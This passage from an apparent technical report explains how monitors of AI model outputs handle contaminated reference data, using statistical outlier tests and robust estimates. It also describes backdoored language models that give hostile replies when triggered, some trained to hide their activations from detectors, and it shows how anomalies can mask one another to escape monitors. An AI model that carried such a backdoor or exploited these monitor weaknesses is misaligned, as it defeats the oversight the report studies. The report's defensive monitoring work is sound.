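It may seem easier to delete the highest-scoring references, since many are likely to be anomalies. Some of them are normal, though, and deleting those makes ordinary outputs look less varied than they are. The threshold ends up too low, and the monitor raises too many false alarms. Bashari and colleagues tested this blind trimming under favourable conditions, by deleting exactly as many references as there were anomalies. They compared it with a method called Label-Trim, in which a person labels the 50 highest-scoring references and removes only the real anomalies. The actual false-alarm rates for TinyImageNet at the 3 percent target were:

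| References | 1% contamination | 3% contamination | 5% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| After blind trimming | 3.6% | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| After Label-Trim | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Clean | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

Blind trimming raised the power to about 0.54 at 5 percent contamination, above the 0.41 of the detector with clean references. But it did this by exceeding the false-alarm rate the operator had chosen, so the gain is not evidence of better detection. If the scores had been no better than random, deleting the top 5 percent would have raised the false-alarm rate to about 7.9 percent. The actual rate was 5.4 percent, which means that many of the deleted references were normal.

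A designer may still accept this error in return for a simple method. *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deletes the top 2 percent of its reference scores and allows for up to 2 percent contamination. It guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most α + 0.04, where α is the target rate. If the target is 1 percent, the bound is 5 percent, so there could be five times as many false alarms as intended.

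The error can also accumulate. Suppose each week a monitor flags outputs scoring above the 99th percentile of its baseline, deletes them without review, and uses the rest as the next week's baseline. Even with no anomalies, the false-alarm rate rises from 1 percent in the first week to 1.99 percent in the second and about 9.6 percent in the tenth, because each new baseline lacks the high-scoring normal outputs that the previous threshold removed.

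Label-Trim avoids this because it keeps the normal outputs that a person has checked. At the 3 percent target, it raised power by a factor of 1.04 at 1 percent contamination, 1.14 at 3 percent and 1.19 at 5 percent. These gains are about half to two thirds of those from fully clean references. At the highest contamination rate, the reference set contained 150 anomalies, so 50 labels could not remove them all.

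The same 50 labels helped more at the 1 percent false-alarm target. With 3,000 references, the threshold depends mainly on the top 30 scores, and the person had checked all of those. Label-Trim matched the power of the clean references at 1 percent contamination, came very close at 3 percent, and had about 96 percent of that power at 5 percent. Bashari and colleagues prove that Label-Trim's false-alarm rate stays near or below the target if there are at most α(n + 1) labels, which is 30 here. The experiment used more labels than that, but the rate still did not exceed 1 percent.

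Using the 50 labels to build a small, clean reference set instead worked much worse. Even if all 50 randomly chosen references are normal, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, so a monitor with a 1 percent target cannot flag anything. Its power in the experiments was zero. At the 3 percent target, this method found fewer TinyImageNet anomalies than the original contaminated references. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent needs at least 999 references, so an operator with few labels may do better to partly clean a large set than to use a small, fully clean one.

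### When contamination changes the scores

Contamination can also change how a detector ranks outputs if the detector compares each new output with the trusted examples themselves. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) develops such a detector and tests what happens when some of its trusted examples are anomalies. The detector is meant to flag outputs that a model produces through unusual internal processes. The paper mostly studies backdoors, hidden behaviours that a model learns in training and shows only when the input contains a trigger.

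The method runs the model with many slightly different versions of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. For the new input and each trusted example, it scores how well each version still predicts the original model's output. If the model uses the same internal processes for two inputs, a change that disrupts its predictions for one will tend to disrupt them for the other. The detector calculates the correlation between the new input's scores and each trusted example's scores across all the versions. In its basic form, it averages these correlations and flags the output as anomalous if the average is low.

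In the language-model tests, Keenan and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to give a hostile reply when a trigger was present. They measured detection with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal output. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Backdoor in Gemma 2 2B | New method | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four methods based on activations |
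|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.972 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.982 | 0.554 | 0.761 |
| A fixed tag, with training that made activations look normal | 1.000 | 0.660 | 0.910 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model from Meta, the method scored between 0.987 and 0.992 with the fixed tag. These tests left out cases where the model had not learned the intended behavior, so they measure how well the method detects a backdoor that works. The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per output on Gemma, compared with about a tenth of a second for the other methods. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using it to check outputs that a faster monitor has already flagged.

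The test data for each Gemma backdoor contained 313 normal and 313 triggered outputs, so half were potential anomalies. That is far more than a monitor could handle if it estimated its standard for normal outputs from the same batch. The triggered outputs could not mask one another here because the method compared each output only with a clean trusted set.

Keenan and colleagues then tested the method with contaminated trusted sets, using an image classifier rather than a language model. The classifier had a backdoor triggered by a faint pattern blended into the picture, and up to 5 percent of the images in each trusted set carried the same pattern. They measured the AUROC of three versions of the method. The first averages the correlations with all trusted images. The second averages them within each class, such as cats or aeroplanes, and uses the highest class average. The third also uses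 class averages, but its measure of agreement accounts for differences in size as well as correlation.

| Trusted images with the same trigger | Average over all images | Highest class average | Highest class average, with agreement in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| 1% | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| 2% | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.951 |
| 5% | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.908 |

The version that was best with clean data became the worst at 5 percent contamination. Its chance of ranking a triggered image as more normal than a clean one rose from 0.3 percent to 12.2 percent, possibly because the model assigns every triggered image to the same class. If all the contaminating images were in that class of the trusted set, they would make up about a third of the class, and new triggered images would correlate strongly with them.

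Contaminating the trusted set with images that had a different trigger had almost no effect. Even at 5 percent contamination, no version's AUROC fell by more than 0.002. Those images relied on other internal processes, so they did not make the new anomalies look familiar. With this method, an anomaly in the trusted set mainly masks others of its own kind, whereas with a conformal threshold, any anomaly that scores high enough can mask others, whatever produced it.

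Keenan and colleagues conclude that performance "degrades gracefully", which fairly describes the ranking. But the AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag far too many outputs to review. The AUROC can therefore fall only modestly even when the monitor loses much of its power at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

The AUROC also does not reflect errors in the threshold. Keenan and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold that flags, for example, 5 percent of the trusted set. If 5 percent of that set carries the trigger, those images could make up most or all of the flagged 5 percent. The threshold would then fall among the anomalies' scores, and the monitor would miss many anomalies even if the ranking were still good. They also suggest an adaptive threshold based on the scores of recent outputs, which would make masking possible even with a clean trusted set.

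## Can repeated testing uncover anomalies that hide one another?

A monitor that finds an anomaly can remove it from the data, recalculate its standard for what is normal and test again. Repeating this might undo masking if removing each anomaly exposes the next. Statisticians call this procedure an inward test because it starts with the most extreme value and works towards the centre. An outward test sets aside every value that might be an outlier, calculates the standard from the rest and then tests the values it set aside, starting with the least extreme.

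### Why repeating Grubbs' test fails

An analyst can repeat Grubbs' test, removing the most extreme value each time the result is significant and stopping at the first result that is not. This can work when the outliers lie at very different distances from the rest of the data, because the farthest one stands out despite the others. When several outliers have similar values, masking can make the first result non-significant, so the procedure ends without removing anything.

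Repeated testing can miss anomalies that hide one another because it stops once a test finds nothing. In GraphPad's example with two outliers, the first test finds neither, although removing either one would have exposed the other. A monitor has the same weakness if it refits its standard only after reviewers confirm an anomaly. If the first pass flags nothing, reviewers have nothing to confirm, and the anomalies continue to distort the standard.

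### Testing several values as a block

A block test avoids this by judging several values together. The best-known one is the Tietjen–Moore test, which NIST's *Tietjen-Moore Test for Outliers* describes. The analyst chooses a number k, removes the k values farthest from the mean, and calculates

E = (sum of squares without those k values) / (sum of squares of all values),

where each sum of squares adds up the squared distances from the mean of the values it covers. If the k values cause most of the scatter, E is close to 0. The analyst finds the critical value by simulating clean samples of the same size, typically 10,000 of them. If E is below it, the test declares all k values outliers, and otherwise it declares none. In GraphPad's example with k = 2, removing both outliers eliminates about 92 percent of the sum of squares, so the two no longer protect each other.

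The block size k must be exactly right, because too small a block can cause masking and too large a block can cause swamping.

NIST's example may contain a case of this swamping. It has 15 measurements of the apparent size of Venus, and the two most extreme are −1.40 and 1.01. With k = 2, E is 0.292, below the critical value of 0.317, so the test flags both as outliers. Grubbs' test on the same data gives −1.40 a score of 2.57, just above the critical value of 2.55. After −1.40 is removed, 1.01 scores only 2.22, below the new critical value of 2.51. So 1.01 is flagged only when it is tested together with −1.40, and nobody knows whether it was really an error.

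Simulations can settle such questions because the experimenter knows which values are outliers. *Multiple outlier detection tests for parametric models* (Bagdonavičius and Petkevičius, 2019) examined a related test by Hawkins that adds up the scores of the largest value, the two largest, and so on up to the five largest. In samples of 100 with one very remote outlier, the test found the outlier but also flagged four normal values on average. With five remote outliers, it flagged almost no normal values but missed one outlier on average.

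Trying several block sizes and keeping the most significant result does not reveal the right block size. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* applied block tests to simulated samples of 30 values, testing blocks of one to ten values at a time. Masking was worst when five outliers formed a tight cluster, and swamping was common even with only one large outlier. As the block grew beyond the true number of outliers, the share of significant results fell only slowly, so the smallest p-value was a poor guide to that number.

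### The generalized ESD test

Bernard Rosner's generalized extreme Studentized deviate (ESD) test, published in 1983, requires only an upper limit on the number of outliers. NIST's *Generalized ESD Test for Outliers* gives the procedure. Starting with n values and an upper limit r, the analyst calculates the same score as in Grubbs' test,

R₁ = max |x − x̄| / s,

where x̄ is the mean and s is the standard deviation. The analyst then removes the value farthest from the mean, recalculates the mean and standard deviation from the remaining n − 1 values to obtain R₂, and continues until there are r statistics. Removal continues whether or not the results are significant. The critical value for step i is

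λᵢ = (n − i) t / √[(n − i − 1 + t²)(n − i + 1)].

Here t is the value that a variable following Student's t distribution with n − i − 1 degrees of freedom stays below with probability

p = 1 − α / [2(n − i + 1)],

and α is the significance level. The number of outliers is the largest i for which Rᵢ exceeds λᵢ. The first i values removed all count as outliers, even if some of the earlier statistics fell short.

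NIST applies the test to 54 values from Rosner's paper, with an upper limit of ten outliers and α at 5 percent. NIST's *Extreme Studentized Deviate Test*, a manual page for its statistical software, lists the value removed at each step. The first six steps are:

| Step | Value removed | Statistic R | Critical value λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.01 | 3.118 | 3.158 |
| 2 | 5.42 | 2.942 | 3.151 |
| 3 | 5.34 | 3.179 | 3.143 |
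| 4 | 4.64 | 2.810 | 3.136 |
| 5 | −0.25 | 2.815 | 3.128 |
| 6 | 4.30 | 2.848 | 3.120 |

The other four statistics are all below 2.4. The last significant result is at step 3, so the test finds three outliers: 6.01, 5.42 and 5.34. Repeated Grubbs' tests would stop at step 1 and find none. The value 5.34 is nearer to the mean than 6.01 was, but it gets a higher score because removing the two larger values reduced the standard deviation from 1.18 to 0.99.

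λᵢ equals the critical value of Grubbs' test for the number of values left at that step. NIST lists adjusted critical values as one advantage of the ESD test over repeated Grubbs' tests, but the ESD test has this advantage only if the analyst repeating Grubbs' test keeps using the critical value for the full sample. Otherwise, both procedures use the same test statistics and critical values and differ only in when they stop.

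Continuing past a non-significant test should add few false alarms, because in clean data a later step can be significant only if at least two values are very extreme, which is much rarer than one. According to NIST, Rosner's simulations showed that the critical values are very accurate for 25 or more observations and reasonably accurate for 15 or more. The level α is the chance of any false alarm in a whole clean data set, so an individual value must be very extreme to be flagged. In simulations with 1,000 values, Bagdonavičius and Petkevičius found that the test wrongly flagged an average of 0.05 normal values per data set.

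The evidence for three outliers in Rosner's data is not strong. The test finds none at a significance level of 2.5 percent. At 10 percent it again finds three, whereas repeated Grubbs' tests would remove 6.01 and then stop. The test assumes that ordinary values follow a normal distribution, and NIST's plot of the data casts doubt on this. The three values may be the upper end of a skewed distribution.

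### Working outwards from a clean core

The ESD test removes the most extreme values one at a time. The analyst can then count outliers from the inside out, starting at the last step and working back until a result is significant. A fully outward test also applies this idea to the comparison itself. To test whether the fifth-largest value is an outlier, it deletes the four larger ones and compares the fifth with the fifth-largest value normally expected in a clean sample.

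*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* compares the two directions on 50 values from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, in which small values are common and large ones increasingly rare. The inward test was protected against masking because it measured each value against the sum of all but the ten largest. The block test was given the true number of outliers, which was an advantage. The table shows how often each test declared at least one outlier, with a false-alarm target of 10 percent per data set.

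| Outliers in the data | Inward test | Outward test | Block test of the correct size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| One, near 7 | 64% | 30% | 69% |
| Five, clustered near 5 | 4% | 91% | 38% |
| Five, scattered beyond the normal values | 95% | 96% | 98% |

The inward test nearly always missed the cluster. A value of 5 is not surprising as the largest of 50 values from this distribution, so the test usually stopped at once. The fifth-largest value of a clean sample averages only about 2.4, so a fifth-largest value near 5 is very surprising, but the test missed the cluster because it didn't take into account how many values were large. Little of this failure is masking in the narrow sense, because the test would rarely have flagged a single outlier near 5 either.

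Despite its advantage, the outward test found the single outlier less than half as often as the inward test, because each of its comparisons had to be stricter. It makes up to ten, any of which can cause a false alarm, so the experimenters had to lower the significance level of each to 1.8 percent to keep the overall false-alarm rate near 10 percent. When the outward test raised a false alarm on clean data, it typically declared six outliers, whereas the inward test declared one.

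Observations with several variables have no simple order from smallest to largest, so an outward test has to construct one. Ali Hadi proposed a way to do this in 1992 and modified it in 1994. His procedure ranks observations by a distance based on the median of each variable and takes the most central ones as a small core. It then uses the core's mean and covariance matrix to recalculate every observation's Mahalanobis distance, and enlarges the core with the closest observations. It repeats this until the closest observation outside the core lies beyond a limit, then classifies all observations outside the core as outliers.

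The limit in Hadi's procedure adjusts for the number of observations, but not properly for the core containing only the most central ones. Riani, Atkinson and Cerioli (2009) show in *Finding an unknown number of multivariate outliers* that this limit is far too high until the last step. A similar procedure for regression, by Hadi and Simonoff, rarely raised false alarms in other researchers' simulations but also detected few moderate outliers.

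The forward search, which Riani and colleagues use instead, grows a core in much the same way but compares each step with what happens in clean data. It starts with a few observations that are not outliers in any two-dimensional view of the data. When the core has m observations, the search uses the core's mean and covariance matrix to calculate every observation's distance from the core, and the m + 1 closest observations become the next core. An observation can therefore leave the core as well as enter it. At each step, the search records the distance of the closest observation outside the core. If that observation is an outlier relative to the core, so are all the others outside the core.

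To judge these distances, Riani and colleagues calculated how large they would be at each step in clean normal data of the same size. The 99 percent envelope, for example, is the curve that the distance exceeds at a given step in only 1 percent of clean data sets. A single crossing means little, because a search has many steps. In a similar search for regression with 100 observations, Atkinson and Riani found that the distance crossed the 99 percent envelope at least once during the second half in 19.6 percent of clean data sets. Even three crossings in a row occurred in 4.6 percent. The rules for declaring a signal are therefore stricter in the middle of the search, where there are more chances for an accidental crossing:

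| Stage of the search | What counts as a signal |
|---|---|
| Central part | Three consecutive distances above the 99.99% envelope, or one above the 99.999% envelope |
| Final part (about the last 13 steps for 200 observations) | Two consecutive distances above the 99.9% envelope and one above the 99% envelope |
| Two observations left outside | A distance above the 99.9% envelope |
| One observation left outside | A distance above the 99% envelope, which indicates a single outlier |

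After confirming a signal, the search counts the outliers by comparing the core with envelopes for gradually larger samples until an observation stands out. Riani and colleagues illustrate this with six measurements of each of 100 forged Swiss banknotes. The distance peaked when the core contained 85 notes. Samples of 84 and 85 notes showed no outliers, but the 86th note was a clear outlier, so the search counted it and the remaining 14 as outliers. These 15 notes form a loose cluster and may be the work of a second forger.

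After the peak, the distances fell because the first note from the cluster to enter the core shifted the mean and covariance matrix slightly towards the others, making them look less remote. Stronger masking can bring the distance back inside the envelopes by the end of the search. Atkinson and Riani found this in data on 509 supermarket customers, some of whom spent much less than their number of visits and other details would predict. Several of the last customers to enter lay outside the envelope, but the last one lay inside it. An analyst who tested only the most extreme customer against all the others would have found no outliers.

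In simulations by Riani and colleagues, the forward search stayed close to its intended false-alarm rate of 1 percent, finding outliers in 1.0 to 1.5 percent of clean data sets. These had 100 to 1,000 observations of five or ten variables. The researchers then made 30 percent of the observations outliers by shifting every variable. Masking made the ordinary Mahalanobis test fail completely, whereas the forward search found more of the outliers as the shift grew. However, the method's designers ran these tests themselves and used normally distributed data, which suits the method. *The identification of multiple outliers* (Davies and Gather, 1993) adds some theoretical support for working outwards, showing that outward tests and methods based on robust estimates can withstand the largest possible share of contamination before they break down.

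### Applying the tests to a stream of model outputs

The upper limit in the ESD test has to be high enough for the number of anomalies in the traffic. In Rosner's data, a test with a limit of two would have ended before its only significant step and found no outliers. Bagdonavičius and Petkevičius measured the effect in samples of 1,000 normally distributed values with 100 outliers. The outliers lay more than about four standard deviations from the mean, a distance that values in clean samples of this size rarely reach. The table shows how many of the 100 outliers the test missed on average.

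| Average distance beyond the border, in standard deviations | Limit of 5 | Limit of 15 | Limit of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 56 |
| 1 | 97 | 96 | 50 |
| 4 | 95 | 85 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 85 | 0 |

A test that can declare at most five outliers must miss at least 95 of the 100. When the outliers were near the border, it usually missed even those five, because the remaining outliers still inflated the standard deviation after five removals. A high limit did almost no harm when there were few outliers. With five outliers close to the border, the test missed 2.12 of them on average with a limit of 400 and 2.15 with a limit of five. Bagdonavičius and Petkevičius therefore recommend setting the limit at 40 percent of the data.

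For a monitor, this means setting the limit as a share of the traffic rather than a fixed number. If a fault affects one output in a thousand, a million outputs contain 1,000 anomalies, and a limit of ten would leave at least 990 undetected. A high limit takes little computation when each output has a single score. The program can sort the scores once, then at each step remove a value from one end and update the mean and standard deviation.

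Even with a high limit, the test missed about half of the outliers near the border. This average probably combines data sets in which the test found nearly all of these outliers with others in which it found none. The last few outliers to be removed have to stand out against the normal values. If they do not, the larger group that includes them is even harder to detect.

The assumption of normality matters more as the stream grows, because the critical values lie farther out in the tail. With α at 5 percent, the first critical value is about 3.2 standard deviations for 54 values and about 5.5 for a million. If the scores instead follow an exponential distribution, about 1,600 in a million would lie beyond the first critical value even with no anomalies present. Removing them reduces the standard deviation, which puts more scores beyond the critical values. The ESD test would therefore declare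 about 2,000 outliers, when the operator expected only a 5 percent chance of any false alarm.

A test designed for exponential data has the same problem if the tail is heavier than exponential. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* tested clean samples of 30 observations from a heavier-tailed distribution and found false alarms in 30 to 50 percent of them, against a target of 10 percent. A statistical check of the distribution would have missed the mismatch about half the time. A monitor has far more data for checking the shape of its scores, but if the data come from live traffic, anomalies may be making the tail look heavy. An operator with a clean sample large enough to determine the tail's shape could use it as a trusted set, and would then have less need for the ESD test.

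Masking can also change the order in which a procedure removes values. Suppose 40 percent of the scores are anomalies that lie five standard deviations above the normal average. The overall mean is then two standard deviations above the normal average and three below the anomalies. About 16 percent of normal outputs are farther from that mean than the anomalies, so the ESD test begins by removing normal outputs. It then counts every value removed up to its last significant step as an outlier, including these normal outputs.

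The risk is greater when each output has many variables. In the earlier example with 100 variables, the copies of one faulty reply lay closer to the mean than normal outputs did, so a test that removes the most distant outputs would remove normal ones first. An outward test could start with the copies as its core and treat normal outputs as outliers.

The danger depends on how the software chooses the core. *mvBACON*, an R program for a later procedure by Hadi and colleagues, starts with four times as many observations as there are variables, up to half the data. Its options for choosing them include the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, which would favour the copies in this example, and a distance from the medians. The forward search's two-dimensional views also offer some protection, but less as the number of variables grows. For example, a shift of 20 Mahalanobis units spread evenly over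 100 independent variables is only two standard deviations in each variable and about 2.8 in any pair.

Building a core one observation at a time is also slow. A forward search through a million outputs would recalculate a million distances at each of nearly a million steps, or about a trillion distances. Hadi's later procedure reduces the work by adding observations in blocks. An operator could instead search a random sample of 1,000 outputs, which would show a fault that affects 10 percent of traffic but would usually contain no examples of a fault that affects one output in 10,000.

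## How do robust estimates resist masking, and what do they cost?

Inward and outward tests try to identify the clean part of a data set by removing or adding outputs step by step. A monitor can instead keep all the outputs, estimate what is normal with a method that a minority of anomalies cannot move far, and measure every output against that estimate.

### The median and the MAD

When each output has a single score, the usual robust estimates are the median and the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The median is the middle score. To find the MAD, the analyst takes the distance of every score from the median, ignoring the sign, and finds the median of those distances. Half of all normally distributed values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 (which is 1/0.6745) gives an estimate of the standard deviation. The robust score of a value x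 is then

(x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD).

Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, recommend flagging values with robust scores above 3.5 or below -3.5. They give an example with eight values between 2.1 and 2.6 and two outliers, 8.2 and 8.3. The outliers have ordinary z-scores of 1.87 and 1.91, but their robust scores are about 26.

Rosner's 54 values are a harder case. The two middle values are 2.09 and 2.10, so the median is 2.095. The MAD is 0.545, which gives an estimated standard deviation of 0.808. The ordinary standard deviation, which the largest values inflate, is 1.18.

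| Value | Ordinary z-score | Robust score |
|---|---|---|
| 6.01 | 3.12 | 4.85 |
| 5.42 | 2.62 | 4.12 |
| 5.34 | 2.55 | 4.02 |
| 4.64 | 1.96 | 3.15 |

A cutoff of 3.5 flags the top three values, the same three that the ESD test found, and needs no upper limit on the number of outliers. This agreement is weak evidence that the three are outliers, because both methods assume normality, which NIST questions for these data.

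Contamination still affects the median and the MAD, but much less. If 10 percent of outputs are anomalies far above the rest, the median rises by 0.14σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the normal outputs, and the scaled MAD rises from σ to 1.14σ. The next table compares anomaly scores in a large data set where all the anomalies lie at the same distance from the average of the normal outputs.

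| Share of anomalies | Ordinary z-score at 5σ | Robust score at 5σ | Ordinary z-score at 10σ | Robust score at 10σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.25 | 4.63 | 3.98 | 9.33 |
| 10% | 2.54 | 4.25 | 2.86 | 8.61 |
| 20% | 1.83 | 3.39 | 1.95 | 7.00 |
| 30% | 1.43 | 2.41 | 1.50 | 5.13 |

The robust score has no upper limit, so sufficiently extreme anomalies remain detectable, but moderate ones can still mask one another. At 5σ, a group making up 20 percent of the outputs scores just below the cutoff of 3.5, although a lone anomaly at that distance would easily exceed it.

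The MAD can also fail when there are no anomalies. If more than half of the outputs have exactly the same score, as they might if most replies were the same standard refusal, the MAD is zero and the rule flags every output with a different score.

### Breakdown points of estimates and of detectors

An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that, if contaminated, can make the estimate arbitrarily wrong. A single extreme value can move the mean or the standard deviation without limit, so their breakdown point is one observation, however large the data set. The median and the MAD have a breakdown point of about half the data. A higher breakdown point would be of little use, because any such method would treat a group that makes up most of the data as normal.

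Davies and Gather applied the idea to the detector as a whole. A detector's masking breakdown point is the smallest share of anomalies that can stop it from recognising an arbitrarily extreme outlier. Its swamping breakdown point is the smallest share that can make it treat a normal observation as an arbitrarily extreme outlier.

Two anomalies are enough to cause the worst kind of masking in a rule based on the mean and standard deviation. Suppose one of 10,000 outputs lies a million σ from the average of the normal outputs and another lies 1,000σ away. The first raises the standard deviation to about 10,000σ, so the second has a z-score of about 0.09. Masking can therefore require a far smaller share of anomalies when they differ in size than when they are identical. With the median and the MAD, the second anomaly would score about 1,000.

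A high breakdown point does not help detect anomalies that look normal to begin with. Iglewicz and Hoaglin describe 20 hypothetical measurements, four of which are errors from a wrongly set instrument. One of the errors is 17.64, and all the other values lie between 7.36 and 7.92. The value 17.64 has a robust score of about 57, but no other value scores above 2.2, so the monitor would miss the other three errors. These are ordinary misses rather than masking, because removing 17.64 would not reveal them.

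### The minimum covariance determinant

Outputs with several variables need a robust version of the Mahalanobis distance. *Unmasking Multivariate Outliers and Leverage Points* (Rousseeuw and van Zomeren, 1990) proposed computing the distance using very robust estimates of the centre and covariance matrix. For regression, it proposed plotting each case's residual from a robust fit against the robust distance of its predictors. An ordinary fit can confuse cases with unusual predictors that follow the fitted relationship with those that break it, but this plot separates them.

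A popular way to obtain the robust estimates is the minimum covariance determinant, or MCD, which Rousseeuw introduced in the 1980s. The determinant of a covariance matrix is a single number that grows with the volume the data occupy, so a small determinant means a compact group. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, describe the method, which has six steps for a data set of n outputs:

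1. Choose a number h between half of n and n, often three quarters of n.
2. Find the h outputs whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant.
3. Use their mean as the centre. Multiply their covariance matrix by a correction factor, because leaving out the more distant outputs makes the spread look too small.
4. Calculate the distance of all n outputs from this centre, and keep those within a cutoff that 97.5 percent of normal outputs should satisfy.
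5. Recalculate the mean and covariance matrix from the outputs kept. This is called reweighting, because outputs beyond the cutoff get a weight of zero and the others a weight of one.
6. Calculate every output's distance again with the new estimates. These are the robust distances, and the monitor flags outputs for which they are too large.

Step 2 can be carried out exactly only on small data sets, because there are about 2.4 × 10²³ ways to choose even 75 outputs from 100. The FastMCD algorithm therefore starts from a few outputs chosen at random, one more than the number of variables, and calculates their mean and covariance matrix. It takes the h outputs closest to that mean, recalculates the mean and covariance matrix from them, and repeats. The determinant never rises from one set of h outputs to the next, so the process settles. It may settle on a poor solution, so the algorithm tries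 many random starts and keeps the best result.

Hubert and colleagues tested the method on 59 Italian wines of one type. When they used only two of the 13 measured constituents, malic acid and proline, three wines appeared to be mild outliers by ordinary Mahalanobis distance, while eight were clear outliers by robust distance. With all 13 constituents, seven wines stood out by robust distance, and ordinary distance flagged none of these seven. Nobody knows which of the wines, if any, came from a different process, so the example shows that the methods differ but does not measure a gain in power.

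### How masking can survive a robust fit

The choice of h limits how much contamination the MCD can resist. When h is three quarters of the data, the breakdown point is about 25 percent. If 30 percent of outputs are anomalies, only 70 percent are normal, so any subset of size h must include anomalies that make up at least 5 percent of the whole data set.

Li and Jin (2026), in *Data-Adaptive Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation*, simulated this with 2,000 observations of 200 variables, 30 percent of them outliers in a tight cluster. The estimated centre was on average 113 units from the true one when h was fixed at three quarters, compared with 0.26 when h was chosen from the data. When the outliers lay in many different directions, the fixed h worked well, because the outliers in the initial subset did not mask one another and the reweighting step removed them.

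To choose h, Li and Jin gradually enlarge the subset from about half of the data and record the distance of the nearest observation outside it, much as the forward search does. They stop at the first lasting peak in this distance. In their simulations with distant outliers, this rule kept on average 89 percent of the data when 10 percent were outliers and 70 percent when 30 percent were. On the 100 forged Swiss banknotes, it chose a subset of 85, the size at which the distance had also peaked in the forward search. The rule needs a setting for how long a peak must last, and Li and Jin chose theirs because it worked across these same simulations.

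Masking can also occur well below the breakdown point, because staying below it guarantees only that the estimate remains finite. In the earlier example with 100 variables, 10 percent of the outputs are copies of one faulty reply. If the MCD subset covers three quarters of the data and includes every copy, the copies make up about 13 percent of it. They add scatter in one direction but reduce the variance by about 13 percent in each of the other 99, and together these reductions shrink the determinant by a factor of more than a million. The subset with the smallest determinant therefore includes the copies, unless they lie thousands of standard deviations from the normal outputs. The method then treats the faulty reply as typical. With only ten variables, it would exclude the copies once they were about seven standard deviations away.

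An approximate algorithm may avoid this trap by failing to find the smallest determinant. Li and Jin used an algorithm that scores each observation with the median and MAD along many random directions, then keeps the observations whose worst scores are lowest. It handled identical outliers that made up 10 percent of 2,000 observations of 200 variables, even with h fixed at three quarters. A monitor's resistance to masking can therefore depend on how its software searches as well as on the estimate the software is meant to calculate.

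### False alarms from robust distances

Critics objected early on that robust distances flag too many points. Hawkins and Cook (1990) published a comment, *Outliers Everywhere*, alongside Rousseeuw and van Zomeren's paper. Riani and colleagues take the comment's title to mean that the method's real false-alarm rate may be far above the stated 1 or 5 percent.

*Some Perspectives on Multivariate Outlier Detection* (Cerioli, Atkinson and Riani, 2011) separates two causes of false alarms. First, analysts commonly test each observation at a level of about 2.5 percent without allowing for the number of tests. Even with perfect distances, this produces about five false alarms in 200 normal outputs and 25,000 in a million. Second, the cutoff comes from the chi-squared distribution, which describes robust distances well only in very large samples. In moderately large samples, especially with many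 variables, more normal observations exceed the cutoff than this distribution predicts.

Cerioli and colleagues give the example of anti-fraud services that look for suspicious transactions in European trade data. There are hundreds of transactions in each of thousands of markets, so uncorrected tests would produce too many false signals to investigate. Monitors of model outputs have the same problem on a larger scale.

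Better cutoffs can fix much of this. One method simulates clean data of the same size and sets the cutoff from the results. Another uses one distribution for the observations kept in the reweighting step and a different one for those dropped, because an observation that helped determine the centre tends to lie closer to it. With the second method, Cerioli and Farcomeni found a false alarm in 4.4 to 4.8 percent of clean data sets, against a target of 5 percent.

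Such strict control reduces the power to detect outliers, so they also tested a rule that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged observations. In data sets of 2,000 observations that included 200 outliers with the largest shift tested, this rule wrongly flagged about eight normal observations on average, compared with almost none for the strict rule. A reviewer who already has some 200 real anomalies to read may accept reading eight more cases to miss fewer anomalies, particularly when the anomalies are faint.

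The cutoff of 3.5 for single scores needs similar care. In Iglewicz and Hoaglin's simulations, it flagged at least one value in roughly 5 to 10 percent of clean samples of 10 to 40 values. It would flag about 465 of a million normally distributed scores.

A needlessly small subset can also cause false alarms. Li and Jin analysed satellite radar measurements of 1,573 pixels, eight of which were documented as clear outliers. The reweighting step excluded 108 pixels when the subset size h was fixed at either half or three quarters of the data, and 51 when h was chosen from the data. All three versions excluded the eight documented outliers, but the other pixels had no labels, so the number of mistakes among the extra exclusions is unknown.

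### Precision and the number of variables

On clean data, a robust estimate is less precise than an ordinary one because it gives little or no weight to many normal outputs. Statisticians measure this loss by relative efficiency. An efficiency of 50 percent means the robust estimate needs twice as many observations to be as precise as the ordinary one. For normally distributed data, the median is about 64 percent as efficient as the mean, and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is about 37 percent as efficient as the standard deviation.

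Hubert and colleagues give these efficiencies for the variances that the MCD estimates:

| Version of the MCD | 2 variables | 10 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the data, no reweighting | 6% | 20.5% |
| Three quarters of the data, no reweighting | 26.2% | 45.9% |
| Half of the data, with reweighting | 45.5% | 82% |

Without reweighting, the most robust version needs about 17 times as many observations as the ordinary estimate to reach the same precision when there are two variables. Reweighting recovers much of the lost precision by bringing back most of the normal observations that the initial subset left out.

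This loss of precision is small for a monitor with heavy traffic and few variables. With 100 clean reference scores, the scaled MAD typically misses the true standard deviation by about 12 percent, compared with 7 percent for the ordinary estimate. With a million scores, the MAD's typical error is about 0.1 percent, which is negligible compared with the effect of even slight contamination.

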